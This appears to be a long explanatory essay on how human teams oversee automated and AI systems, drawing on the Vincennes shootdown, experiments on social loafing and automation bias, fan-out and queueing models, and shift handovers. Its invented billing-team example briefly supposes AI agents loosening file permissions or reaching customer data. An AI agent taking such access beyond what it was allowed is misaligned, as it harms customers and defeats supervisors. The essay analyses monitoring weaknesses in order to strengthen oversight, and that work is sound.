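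The replacement air-warfare coordinator had not finished qualifying. The coordinator's role had also shrunk, largely to that of a console operator. Crist thought this change had removed a second check on reports from the people tracking aircraft.

The information coordinator saw the new air-warfare coordinator as inexperienced and weak, and took the lead. He testified that he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind the senior officers about the aircraft, in case the gunboats distracted them. Towards the end he was reportedly shouting. He meant well, but as a result the most insistent person on the circuit was the one reporting that the aircraft was descending.

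The circuit was meant for a handful of coordinators, but other operators had joined it, and the sound became so poor that the crew had to switch between two circuits. Sailors on the Palau also shared an open circuit, but a bad bearing was likely to show up on their chart.

The large screens on the Vincennes could show a typed label such as "F-14", but not altitude as it changed. All the senior officers could therefore see the wrong identification, while the altitude appeared only on individual readouts. Rogers had a readout but normally relied on operators who were better trained to read it. Fogarty and Crowe both recommended showing altitude on the large screens. Fogarty also asked for further study of stress, and the Navy later funded a long research programme on decision-making in teams like this one.

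### The frigate whose captain saw no threat

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and received much the same information through a data link. Her captain, David Carlson, told the people around him that the aircraft was not a threat. He explained in an interview used in the U.S. Naval Institute article that it was climbing, slow and sending out no radar signals, and that no F-14 had ever attacked a ship in this way.

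Then Carlson heard Rogers announce that he would fire at 20 miles. Carlson went through his reasoning again and reached the same conclusion. But the Vincennes had an intelligence team and Aegis, the Navy's most advanced radar and weapons system, so he thought Rogers "must know something I don't know" and did not tell Rogers his conclusion.

Two of Carlson's crew had meanwhile recognised the transponder code as a commercial flight's. They told Fogarty's investigators they had reported this to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson found out only after the missiles had hit. About 40 seconds before the launch, Sides had broadcast a last warning that apparently included the code, and an operator on the Vincennes remembered another ship coming on the frequency.

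Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes in his short account *The Fog of War* that Carlson had judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. Carlson himself claimed only to have judged that a supposed F-14 was harmless, and he regretted not saying that it did not behave like one. The difference matters because he had partly been considering how close the aircraft would come to Sides, whereas it was going to pass almost directly over the Vincennes. He said this in an interview four years later, when he was openly criticising Rogers, but Fogarty's timeline had already recorded his judgment in 1988.

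Carlson said that if he had spoken up and his crew had come forward, he might have told Rogers that the aircraft looked commercial. It is unclear whether Rogers would have had time to reconsider.

### One number for two aircraft

Rogers explained the reported descent differently. Each ship gave every aircraft a track number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while Sides numbered it 4131. The ships' computers merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting anyone. According to Rogers, another American ship then reassigned 4474 to a Navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the number and read out the jet's details instead of the airliner's.

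Cox presents this as what happened. Dotterway, who interviewed Rogers, found some support for it on the tapes. At 06:52 somebody called up track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was 110 miles to the southeast, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the approaching aircraft flying at about 450 knots, although the airliner's speed was close to 380. Some of the crew also remembered a descent at about 20 miles, which fits the time of the lookup.

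Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, which rules out one kind of mix-up but not the reuse of 4474. The U.S. Naval Institute article objects that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before 4474 reappeared. He had, but he then held his fire at 20 miles, so a report at that point could still have influenced his final decision.

The timing of the later reports is a bigger problem. The system must have dropped 4474 by about 06:53:45, forty seconds after the lookup. The information coordinator began reporting a descent only around then and continued until the missiles left the ship, so those reports cannot have come from the jet's data on a display. The reused number may have started the belief that the plane was diving, but another error is needed to explain why that belief continued.

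Dotterway concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty had supposed, but the evidence is thin. It consists mostly of comparing a few dozen altitudes, many of them recalled from memory, and there is no testimony from the person who made the lookup. The two explanations are also compatible, since a wrong answer to Rogers's question would have seemed to confirm the attack to a crew already convinced of it.

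### What the critics say the investigation left out

In August 1988, the government released a 53-page unclassified version of the report, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The report found no negligence or culpable conduct by any Navy personnel. Crist gave the air adviser a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

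The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that the investigators studied the pressure of the last few minutes without asking who had created it. Rogers had raced towards the gunboats for half an hour. He received permission to fire at 06:41, but Crowe later testified that the boats turned towards Vincennes only at 06:42. Fogarty, by contrast, described the boats as already approaching when Rogers asked for permission. If the critics are right, Rogers could have avoided much of the time pressure that the official account treats as an excuse.

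The article also says that the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters, a fact missing from the 1988 release. Rogers still denied it in 1992, but the fuller release confirms that the ship entered Iranian waters during the engagement. Cox accepts this and adds that film taken on board shows confusion, cheering and shouting among the crew.

Another complaint is that Fogarty gave no opinion on whether the operators who described a dive were telling the truth. He also left unresolved the testimony of at least four people that the airliner had taken off in the wrong direction. "Scenario fulfillment" assumes honest mistakes, but crew members who had just killed 290 people had obvious reasons to remember a dive. Reports of a descent do predate the inquiry, however, since the ship included one in a message to headquarters later on the day of the shootdown.

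These criticisms affect where one would look for a remedy, not the account of how the F-14 label spread or how Montford's warning lapsed. A better display might have helped in the last three minutes, but the captain would have had more attention to spare for the air picture if he had stayed out of the gunfight.

### Correct data, wrong conclusion

Aegis tracked aircraft but people had to identify them, so the Vincennes crew was not supervising an AI system. Their main error was also close to the opposite of automation bias, because they believed each other over an instrument that was right. In 2003, by contrast, American Patriot missile systems misclassified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. Advice to trust the machine would have helped Rogers but misled a Patriot crew, and people supervising an AI system may not know in advance whether it will be right.

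The ship's equipment showed the correct altitude, but the IFF gate stayed at the airport and the aircraft's track number changed without warning. A supervisor who checks the AI's record still has to know which event each entry describes.

The way a guess turned into a fact applies more readily to teams supervising AI, because it depends on how people pass on reports and not on what they are watching. In the invented billing team, Ruth might say that an alert is probably the usual mistyped file name. If Imran then tells Dana that it is a mistyped file name, Dana hears two people agree when only one has looked. She could ask each of them what they have seen. If Imran says that an agent may be reaching customer data, she could ask Ruth to check the log and report back before four o'clock, instead of just nodding. No experiment on the Vincennes tested these habits, and investigators rarely study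 teams that make the same mistakes without causing a disaster, so the case cannot show how often the habits would help.

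## Why a second person checking may add little

General Crist thought the Vincennes had lost a second check on its trackers' reports when the captain reorganised the combat information center. Organisations that want to guarantee a second check often use human redundancy, giving the same check to more than one person. Germany's double reading of mammograms and GitHub's required approvals are examples. The simple calculation used to justify redundancy holds only if neither checker affects the other.

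### What independent checkers would catch

Suppose Imran, who reviews code changes, misses 30 percent of the faulty ones. His company asks Leila, who is exactly as good, to review every change too. If her misses are independent of his, she will miss 30 percent of the faults he missed, so 9 percent of all faults (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both. A third independent reviewer of the same quality would cut this to 2.7 percent. In general, if each of n independent checkers misses a fault with probability q, all of them miss it with probability qⁿ.

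A second checker therefore adds q − q² to the share of faults caught. For Imran and Leila that is 21 percentage points. The gain is largest, at 25 points, when each checker misses half the faults. If Imran missed only 5 percent, Leila would add less than 5 points.

Even reviewers who never meet tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half the faults are easy to see and each reviewer misses 10 percent of those, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50 percent. Each reviewer then misses 30 percent of all faults. Together they miss 1 percent of the easy faults and 25 percent of the hard ones, which comes to 13 percent of all faults, instead of the 9 percent expected if their misses were unrelated. Misleading information can also fool both reviewers at once. For machines, the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat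 Redundancy* gives the rule that no amount of redundancy can reduce the risk of total failure below the risk of a single event that disables every component.

Human checkers also know about each other, unlike the spare parts in a machine, which the political scientist Scott Sagan describes as "unaware of each other's existence" in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. Imran may approve a change sooner because Leila will read it next, and Leila may read it faster because Imran has already approved it.

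### Social loafing

Social loafing is making less effort on a task when others share responsibility for it. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews research in which people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than they did alone. Social loafing also happens when people have to watch for something. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people who had to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when they worked alone.

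The psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams explain loafing by what people expect their effort to achieve. One careful person can often check an automated system completely, so a second person may reasonably wonder whether their own checking adds anything. People loaf more when nobody can tell who did what, when their partner is good at the job, and when their partner is doing the same work. Two supervisors who watch the same reliable AI system and share a log that doesn't record who checked what would meet all these conditions.

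But working with others can also make people try harder. People often do simple, well-practised tasks better in front of others, and some work harder to make up for a weak partner. So we can't predict from theory alone whether a second supervisor will help.

### Two-person crews with an automated aid

Skitka tested this with Kathleen Mosier's group at NASA, in a study published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Of the 144 students she recruited, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. They flew a simulated aircraft on a computer, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and reported their progress across a map. An automated aid announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, whereas the gauges and the map were always right.

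The aid failed to announce six events, each a chance for an omission error, and gave six wrong instructions, each a chance for a commission error. The average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and people working alone. At that average, a person misses 31 percent of the unannounced events. If two people each missed events at that rate independently, both would miss only about 10 percent, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews in each group, the study would probably have detected an advantage that large.

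This may not have been loafing, because Skitka counted errors and did not measure how hard anyone was watching. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so each pair gave the instruments less than two people's full attention. Only the pilots could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something still had to get the pilot to act.

Telling people they must verify every instruction from the aid made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining automation bias to them reduced commission errors from 3.84 under the normal training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. This may be because seeing a wrong instruction reminds people to check it, but nothing reminds them to check when an alert is missing.

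A companion experiment with 80 students, all working alone, shows how much of the problem came from the aid. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the six critical events, compared with 2.44 for students who had it. Overall, though, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

NASA ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots in a flight simulator, and two-person crews made the same kinds of error. Skitka points out that the experiment had no pilots flying alone, so by itself it shows only that a trained colleague does not eliminate automation bias, although later researchers have cited it as evidence that crews do no better than individuals.

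### Counting the checks themselves

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, measured effort directly. Its 36 participants, nearly all students, did three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies, opened and closed valves to change a coolant, and supervised an automated controller that diagnosed one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings. They had five seconds to begin a check before the chamber disappeared, and the controller made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes.

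Some people did all three jobs alone. The others shared the supervision with a partner next to them behind a partition. The experimenters told the pairs that a fault found by either partner would count for both, and that only the team's result mattered. Partners could not talk to each other or see each other's checks.

| Who checked | Full checks out of 144 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
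| One member of a pair | 85 | 59% |
| A pair, counting a check by either member | 125 | 87% |
| Two independent people at the solo rate (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

The last row is calculated from the formula. A person working alone left 22 percent of the diagnoses unchecked. Two such people would both skip 0.22 × 0.22, or just under 5 percent, of the diagnoses, which is about 7 out of 144.

Members of pairs did significantly fewer checks than people working alone. Together, a pair did 13 more checks than a solo operator, but this difference was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person. The figures are also consistent with a real but smaller benefit. A pair left 19 diagnoses unchecked and a solo operator 32, so pairs achieved about half of the improvement the formula predicts. An experiment with 36 people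 is too small to determine whether that improvement was due to chance.

More worryingly, the pairs' lead nearly vanished over time. It was clear in the first two of the experiment's twelve blocks, but then solo operators checked slightly more as they got used to the job, and members of pairs checked slightly less. Nobody knows what would have happened over an eight-hour shift. The controller also never made a mistake in this experiment, so the results measure checking, not faults caught.

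### What individual feedback changes

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) covers two further experiments, this time with failures to find. People in pairs who thought that only the team's result counted each found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined score was no better than a solo operator's. People in other pairs expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They each checked about as much and found about as many failures as solo operators, and together they outperformed a single person. They received no feedback while they worked, so expecting it was enough to produce this result.

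A second person can still help even when each partner performs a quarter worse than they would alone. If someone working alone finds 60 percent of failures, each member of a loafing pair finds 45 percent, and together they find 70 percent if their misses are independent. But if someone working alone finds 90 percent, each member finds 67.5 percent and the pair finds 89 percent, slightly less than one person did. A loafing pair beats one person when the solo rate is below about 89 percent, unless the partners tend to miss the same failures. So loafing reduces the benefit of a second person most on tasks that one person already does well. In earlier Berlin experiments, solo operators were so close to perfect that the researchers could not fairly compare them with pairs.

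Telling people they are accountable may not have the same effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly improve or worsen it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" instrument readings that they expected but that had not been there, much as some of the Vincennes crew remembered a dive.

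Individual feedback requires knowing which faults each person should have caught. With a reliable system, real faults may be too rare to learn much from. Airports already add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage so that screeners see threats more often. The billing company could likewise add a few faulty changes to the review queue, with a safeguard to keep them out of the live software. It could then tell Imran and Leila separately how many each had caught. The Berlin experiments didn't test this method, but it would recreate the condition in which pairs did better.

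### Checking one after the other

In the Berlin experiments described so far, both partners watched at the same time. Imran and Leila would work in sequence, as do people who double-check drug doses in hospitals. Results for sequential checks are more encouraging.

Cymek describes two 2022 experiments, run with Dietrich Manzey, in which one person and then another checked the quality of simulated chemicals while doing two other jobs. Neither inspector loafed when the second could not see the first one's verdicts. But second inspectors who could see the verdicts of a nearly faultless colleague checked much less than people working alone and missed more defects. Even so, pairs found more defects than solo inspectors in both experiments.

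In Cymek's 2024 experiments, participants had no job other than inspection. They searched blurred, grainy images that resembled mammograms for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. They could sharpen only a small area at a time, so the computer recorded where they looked and for how long. Only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E. In the first experiment, inspectors could not see their partner's marks, and those in pairs searched as long and as widely as those working alone. Solo inspectors found an average of 3.58 of the nine targets in each block of images, or 40 percent. Pairs found 6.38, or 71 percent, slightly more than the 64 percent that the formula gives for two people inspecting independently.

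This is the strongest evidence here in favour of a second checker, but the task favoured one because a single person missed most of the targets, leaving plenty for a partner to find. The partners' computers were also not connected, and Cymek combined the scores of people who only believed they were working together. The experiment shows that this belief alone did not make people loaf, but it could not test what happens when partners talk or when one defers to the other.

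Pairs also marked more harmless spots as targets, averaging 3.0 over the whole experiment compared with 1.6 for people working alone. A team that stops an AI agent whenever either reviewer objects will likewise stop more harmless work than a single reviewer would.

In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first, but Cymek had scripted them to be correct for three blocks and then disappear, as if the first inspector had tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9 and solo inspectors 7.6. The difference between second and solo inspectors was not significant. In the last block, pairs found 6.06 of the nine targets and solo inspectors 3.21. Cymek suggests that people may loaf less when no other tasks compete for their attention, though her experiments differed from the earlier ones in several ways.

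How much a second checker adds seems to depend heavily on how reliable the first one is. In a study of document checking that Cymek cites, people who followed a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable one did not. In another study, the first inspector found only 66 percent of the flaws in images of a copper part, and second inspectors showed no sign of loafing, even when told their colleague was highly experienced. A second checker may therefore be least attentive after a colleague who is nearly always right, when any remaining errors are rare and easy to miss. Hiding the first verdict until the second person has decided is a simple precaution, but it is missing when GitHub reviewers can see that a colleague has already approved a change.

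### When the first inspector is a robot

The first checker may also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad soldering. Half worked alone. The others believed that a robotic arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks were correct for the first 72 defects. In the final block of 24, five defects had no mark.

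Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while students following the robot found 3.30. The two groups spent about the same time on the boards and uncovered about the same area. Both said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot were looking without taking in what they saw. If that is right, a company that logs only how long each reviewer keeps a change open would not notice the problem.

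A student and the robot together still did far better than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If students kept all the correct marks, each team missed fewer than two defects in the whole experiment, whereas a student alone missed about 19, or a fifth. But students following the robot were worse at finding the five defects it had not marked. They missed an average of 1.7, about twice the 0.8 that a student as attentive as those who worked alone would have missed.

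This was one small experiment with five critical defects to find, and the robot did not really inspect anything. It also cannot separate social loafing from automation bias, since both would make people look less carefully after a run of correct marks. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* uses the term "algorithmic loafing" for mindlessly following a machine's recommendations, but it reviews how this might arise and does not test it. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the experiment's research team expected motivation to drop much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek said that finding out how big the problem is would take tests on skilled workers in real workplaces.

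For the billing team, the closest case is an AI reviewer that approves a change before Imran sees it. The experiment gives some reason to worry that he will then read the change less attentively without realizing he is doing so. The drop in his attention would depend on how often he has seen the AI reviewer make mistakes.

### Sagan's warning about adding people

If people loaf when two of them check the same work, they might loaf more when three or four do. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns against the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan argues that more guards can reduce security, partly because each guard relies on the others, which he calls social shirking.

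He illustrates this with invented numbers, which *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) sets out in a reply. One guard is 75 percent effective. Each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so two guards are 60 percent effective each, three are 45 percent effective each, and so on. Matthew Bunn, who studied nuclear security at Harvard, changed one detail, so that each new guard lowers effectiveness by 15 percent of what remains instead of 15 points. The figures below apply the independence formula to each assumption.

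| Guards | No loafing | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15 percent per added guard (Bunn) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | over 99% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | over 99% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | over 99% | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps, a third adds nothing and a sixth makes the force useless. Under Bunn's, the force's effectiveness levels off at around 92 percent and then declines very slowly. Bunn finds his assumption more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that a sixth guard makes a force useless. He also notes that being part of a larger group can give people courage. Some guards at American power plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and a stronger force might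 stay and fight.

No public data showed which curve is right, and Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. In the 2016 Berlin experiment, having a partner reduced each person's checking from 78 to 59 percent, a loss of 19 points, more than Sagan assumed for a second guard. But none of the Berlin experiments described here had more than two people checking, and the collapse Sagan describes comes with the fourth, fifth and sixth guards. The data therefore support his assumption that people do less well when a second person is added, but they do not show whether large groups do worse than small ones.

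Sagan gives two other ways redundancy can backfire. An added part can cause a failure that disables all the others, as when an extra jet engine catches fire. People may also take greater risks because they have a backup. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers approved a launch in unusually cold weather. They trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first leaked, but the cold had stiffened both. A company that hires Leila might let its agents make riskier changes because two people now review them. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes a computer simulation of a guard force. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, though a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions.

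### Feeling responsible for what an AI system does

Researchers have begun to study what makes people who oversee AI feel responsible for the outcome. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people each watch a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. In each, they had seven seconds to choose an action. An AI system had ruled out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or only one, depending on the group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

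People with only one option felt less morally responsible for the crash than those with more. They also felt they had understood less and done less to cause it. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. But the single-option group made better decisions than the others, because the simulated AI never ruled out the correct action. Limiting people to one option would stop being safe if the AI could be wrong.

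The participants worked alone, so the experiment did not directly test sharing responsibility with a colleague. But supervisors in a team often narrow each other's choices. If Ruth and Imran bring Dana one recommended action and ask her to approve it, she is in much the same position as someone with a single button. A second workable option might keep her more involved, though Faas and colleagues studied choices that software had removed, and a colleague's recommendation is easier to question.

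Feeling responsible does not guarantee careful checking, either. The students who followed the robot felt as responsible as those who worked alone but missed more defects. In the 2016 experiment, members of pairs knew that they shared the responsibility and reported as much motivation as solo operators, but did a quarter fewer checks. Gaube and colleagues feared that two overseers of the AI hiring system they analysed would each leave responsibility to the other. Both overseers could sincerely say that they feel responsible while each checks less than she would alone, so the employer would have to count the checks each one does, or the faults she catches, to know whether this is happening.

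## How a team divides its attention among many systems

Two people who check the same change have less time to check anything else. A team that supervises many AI systems has to decide how many each person can handle, and whether people keep the same systems or move to whichever one needs help next. Most research on both questions involves robots and drones.

### How many systems one person can handle

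Fan-out is the usual estimate of how many robots one person can supervise. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore its performance.

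fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work for 9 minutes before it is likely to go off course, and a supervisor needs 1 minute to correct it. Fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. While the first agent works alone, the supervisor can spend a minute on each of nine others before the first needs attention again.

Crandall and colleagues treat this as an upper limit for systems that are all alike and don't depend on each other. A single agent that needs correcting after 5 minutes would make the group of ten unmanageable. The limit also falls if the company wants supervisors to catch smaller mistakes, because it then has to assume a shorter neglect time. At 4 minutes, the limit is five agents.

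Ten agents would also keep the supervisor busy every minute of the day. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In this example, that means seven agents. Cummings and Mitchell also add the time a system spends waiting for help:

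fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If an agent in trouble typically waits 2 minutes for help, the estimated number of agents one person can supervise drops from ten to 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. Part of that wait occurs because the supervisor is busy with another agent. The rest comes from lost situation awareness, when the supervisor is free but hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to a simulation in which each person supervised four drones. Including the waits cut their estimates of capacity by up to 67 percent, and problems that operators hadn't noticed caused most of the delay. Even in a highly automated version, where operators dealt only with exceptions, the estimate fell by 36 percent.

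Queues grow much faster than the number of systems. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, modelled one remote pilot making radio calls to air traffic control for a fleet of air taxis. They took the call length, about 14 seconds, from an earlier simulation with real pilots. With 4 aircraft, the pilot was busy 28 percent of the time and a call waited 6 seconds on average. With 12, the pilot was busy 80 percent of the time and a call waited 56 seconds. In one simulated half hour with 12 aircraft, the pilot had no break for eleven and a half minutes. These figures are optimistic because the model assumes that the pilot needs no time to switch between aircraft.

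Systems may still wait a long time for help even when the operator's average load is low. *Reverse to Advance*, a 2026 robotics paper, uses tests on single robots to estimate that one operator helping ten of them would be busy between 9 and 31 percent of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages put no limit on how many robots might call for help at the same time.

Fan-out also assumes that the job stays the same as the number of systems grows. NASA researchers showed operators static mock-ups of a control station for 10 aircraft, and the operators said that so much information would significantly reduce their attention. According to Aerospace America, the researchers concluded that going from 4 aircraft to 10 would change the task and probably require a new interface. That conclusion is based on opinions about mock-ups, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from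 trials with only a few aircraft.

### Fixed systems or a common queue

Imran and Leila, who review code changes in the fictional billing team, could each take six of the twelve agents. Or they could share one queue, with whoever is free reviewing the next change.

In the standard queueing model, jobs wait less in a shared queue than in separate ones. The model assumes that work arrives at random, that most jobs are short and a few are long, and that either person can do any job. If a supervisor with a separate queue is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, a job waits on average ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) times as long as the average job takes. At 80 percent load, that is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. For two supervisors sharing a queue, the figure is ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²), or 0.64 ÷ 0.36, which is about 1.8. The shared queue is faster because Imran is never idle while three changes wait for Leila.

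The model leaves out what each of them knows about particular agents. If Imran always reviews the same six, he may remember that one of them loosened some file permissions yesterday and recognise today's change as a further step. With a common queue, he might see one change and Leila the other. Each would also have to catch up on any agent that the other dealt with last. The right-hand column below shows the results if catching up makes every job 10 percent longer.

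| Load before any catching up | Two separate queues | One common queue | One common queue, jobs 10% longer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 4.3 | 54 |

*Mean wait, as a multiple of the original job length*

Adding 10 percent to a one-minute job means six more seconds. At 80 percent load, that extra time removes nearly all the advantage of sharing a queue. At 90 percent, it is disastrous because it keeps the two supervisors busy 99 percent of the time. A shared queue therefore suits short questions that don't require knowing the history, especially if the team has time to spare. It is less suitable for code review if the reviewer has to work out what an agent has been doing all week.

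### Pairs who shared 24 robots

Several experiments have compared the two arrangements, using simulated robots that search a damaged building for victims. Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, had 24 pairs of people supervise 24 robots. In some pairs, each person controlled 12 robots and could not see the partner's video. In the others, both people could see and control all 24. Each pair did three 25-minute sessions, with different prompts to keep them from spending too long on one robot.

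Pairs found similar numbers of victims under the two arrangements. People who shared the robots reported a lower workload, and the difference was clearest for the partner under more strain. They also talked more, averaging 178 seconds a session compared with 53. Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors.

The partners' individual scores differed more in pairs that shared. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the stronger partner was helping the weaker one. But people also make less effort when they share a check, and if only one partner did so, the scores would differ in much the same way.

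In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien gave 30 pairs joint control of 24 robots and let each pair choose how to organise itself. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots together, 12 divided them up, and seven combined the two approaches. The pairs that worked together found more victims than those that divided the robots.

Differences between the robots may explain part of that result. Half the pairs had robots that planned their own routes, and these pairs found 15.9 victims on average, compared with 12.3 for the rest. Eight of the 11 pairs that shared their robots had this kind, but only three of the 12 that divided them did. An analysis that separated the two factors still found that how a pair organised itself affected the number of victims it found for the area searched. However, the pairs chose whether to share or divide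 the robots, so those who already worked well together may have been more inclined to share.

Sharing robots also caused confusion. Pairs who shared them later deleted nearly half the marks they had put on the map for victims, compared with about 16 percent when each person had their own robots, perhaps because two people who could both see a victim would both mark it.

Related experiments from the same research group are inconclusive. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), pairs with assigned robots searched slightly more of the building than pairs working like a call centre, but did not find more victims. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) called the effects of team organisation "equivocal".

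These experiments were a poor test of the queueing argument. Wang and colleagues found that the self-navigating robots covered as much ground without human help as with it, so there was seldom a queue to share. The sessions were also short and the robots interchangeable, so nobody learned much about any particular robot, and sharing could disrupt little of this knowledge. A team that has supervised the same AI agents for months has more of it to lose.

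Ruth, Imran and Dana at first divided the work by job instead of by agent. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) compared functional teams like theirs, whose members specialise, with divisional teams, whose members each handle every kind of task. The divisional teams coped better when tasks arrived unpredictably, but did worse overall. They communicated infrequently, left vehicles underused and sometimes assigned the same task twice. In a further experiment, tools for sharing information reduced this duplication and improved performance.

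### What gets lost in a handover

Even when a supervisor is assigned a fixed set of systems, someone else takes over all of them at once when the shift ends, usually without having watched any of them that day.

Facts in a log survive a handover well. Suppose Ruth finishes at three o'clock, an hour before the agents go live. Her replacement can read in the log that the system blocked an agent's attempts to open files. But unless Ruth wrote it down, he won't see there that she found the third attempt odd and meant to ask Imran about it. He then has her perception of the events but not her partial comprehension of them. People can also easily drop doubts when they pass information on, as when a "possible F-14" became an F-14 on the Vincennes. If Ruth tells her replacement that an alert is "probably a typing error", he may treat it as closed.

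The systems keep running while a new supervisor catches up. If Dana's replacement needed two minutes for each of the twelve agents, he would be ready after 24 minutes. Dana could pause the agents until then.

In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff asked 13 pilots, air traffic controllers and a dispatcher how remote pilots should pass aircraft to each other. The participants wanted the incoming pilot to watch over the outgoing pilot's shoulder before taking control. Some also suggested that the outgoing pilot stay and watch for a while after the handoff. Others objected that this would limit how many aircraft a team could handle, since two people would be occupied with the same ones.

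They also discussed which aircraft an overloaded pilot should hand over mid-shift. Most preferred to keep the aircraft that was in trouble and hand over the ones flying normally, because a colleague would need longer to understand the troubled one. They made an exception when the normal aircraft was in busy airspace and the troubled one was cruising in a quieter area. They thought the person receiving an aircraft should know the area it was flying in, have time to spare, and be able to look at the flight before accepting it. They could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the other.

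These are the views of experienced people talking through imagined scenarios, and Wolter and Davikoff did not test them. If trouble is harder to explain than normal operation, the reasoning applies to AI agents. Imran would then hand Leila the five agents that are running normally and keep the one whose permission changes worry him.

### How many systems people supervise now

Waymo has 70 remote assistants for 3,000 driverless cars, or about 43 cars each. That figure isn't a fan-out, because nobody watches the cars between requests. It is also a poor measure of how busy the assistants are. The company reports more than 400,000 rides a week, which is about 34 for every hour that an assistant is on duty. If requests lasted ten seconds each, assistants would be busy 9 percent of the time with one request per ride and 94 percent of the time with ten. Waymo has declined to say how often its staff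 step in.

A common queue makes sense here because the questions are short and a large pool rarely has everyone busy. In the standard model, with 70 interchangeable assistants at 80 percent load, a car would wait on average less than a hundredth of the time it takes to handle one request. Waymo's assistants are not fully interchangeable, because each is certified for particular types of question, so the real waits would be longer. The model also covers only cars that ask for help, while a car that misreads a street without asking has, in Cummings and Mitchell's terms, an unlimited waiting time.

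Air taxi supervisors oversee far fewer vehicles. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes an exercise in which the supervisors also had to talk to air traffic control, in routine flight and when something went wrong.

How many software agents one person can supervise depends heavily on who or what checks the work. A researcher could direct dozens of agents writing a mathematical proof in a language that a computer can check, because a program would test every step so that the researcher did not have to. The billing team has no program that can determine whether an agent should be able to read customer records, so it could not safely assign as many agents to each person.

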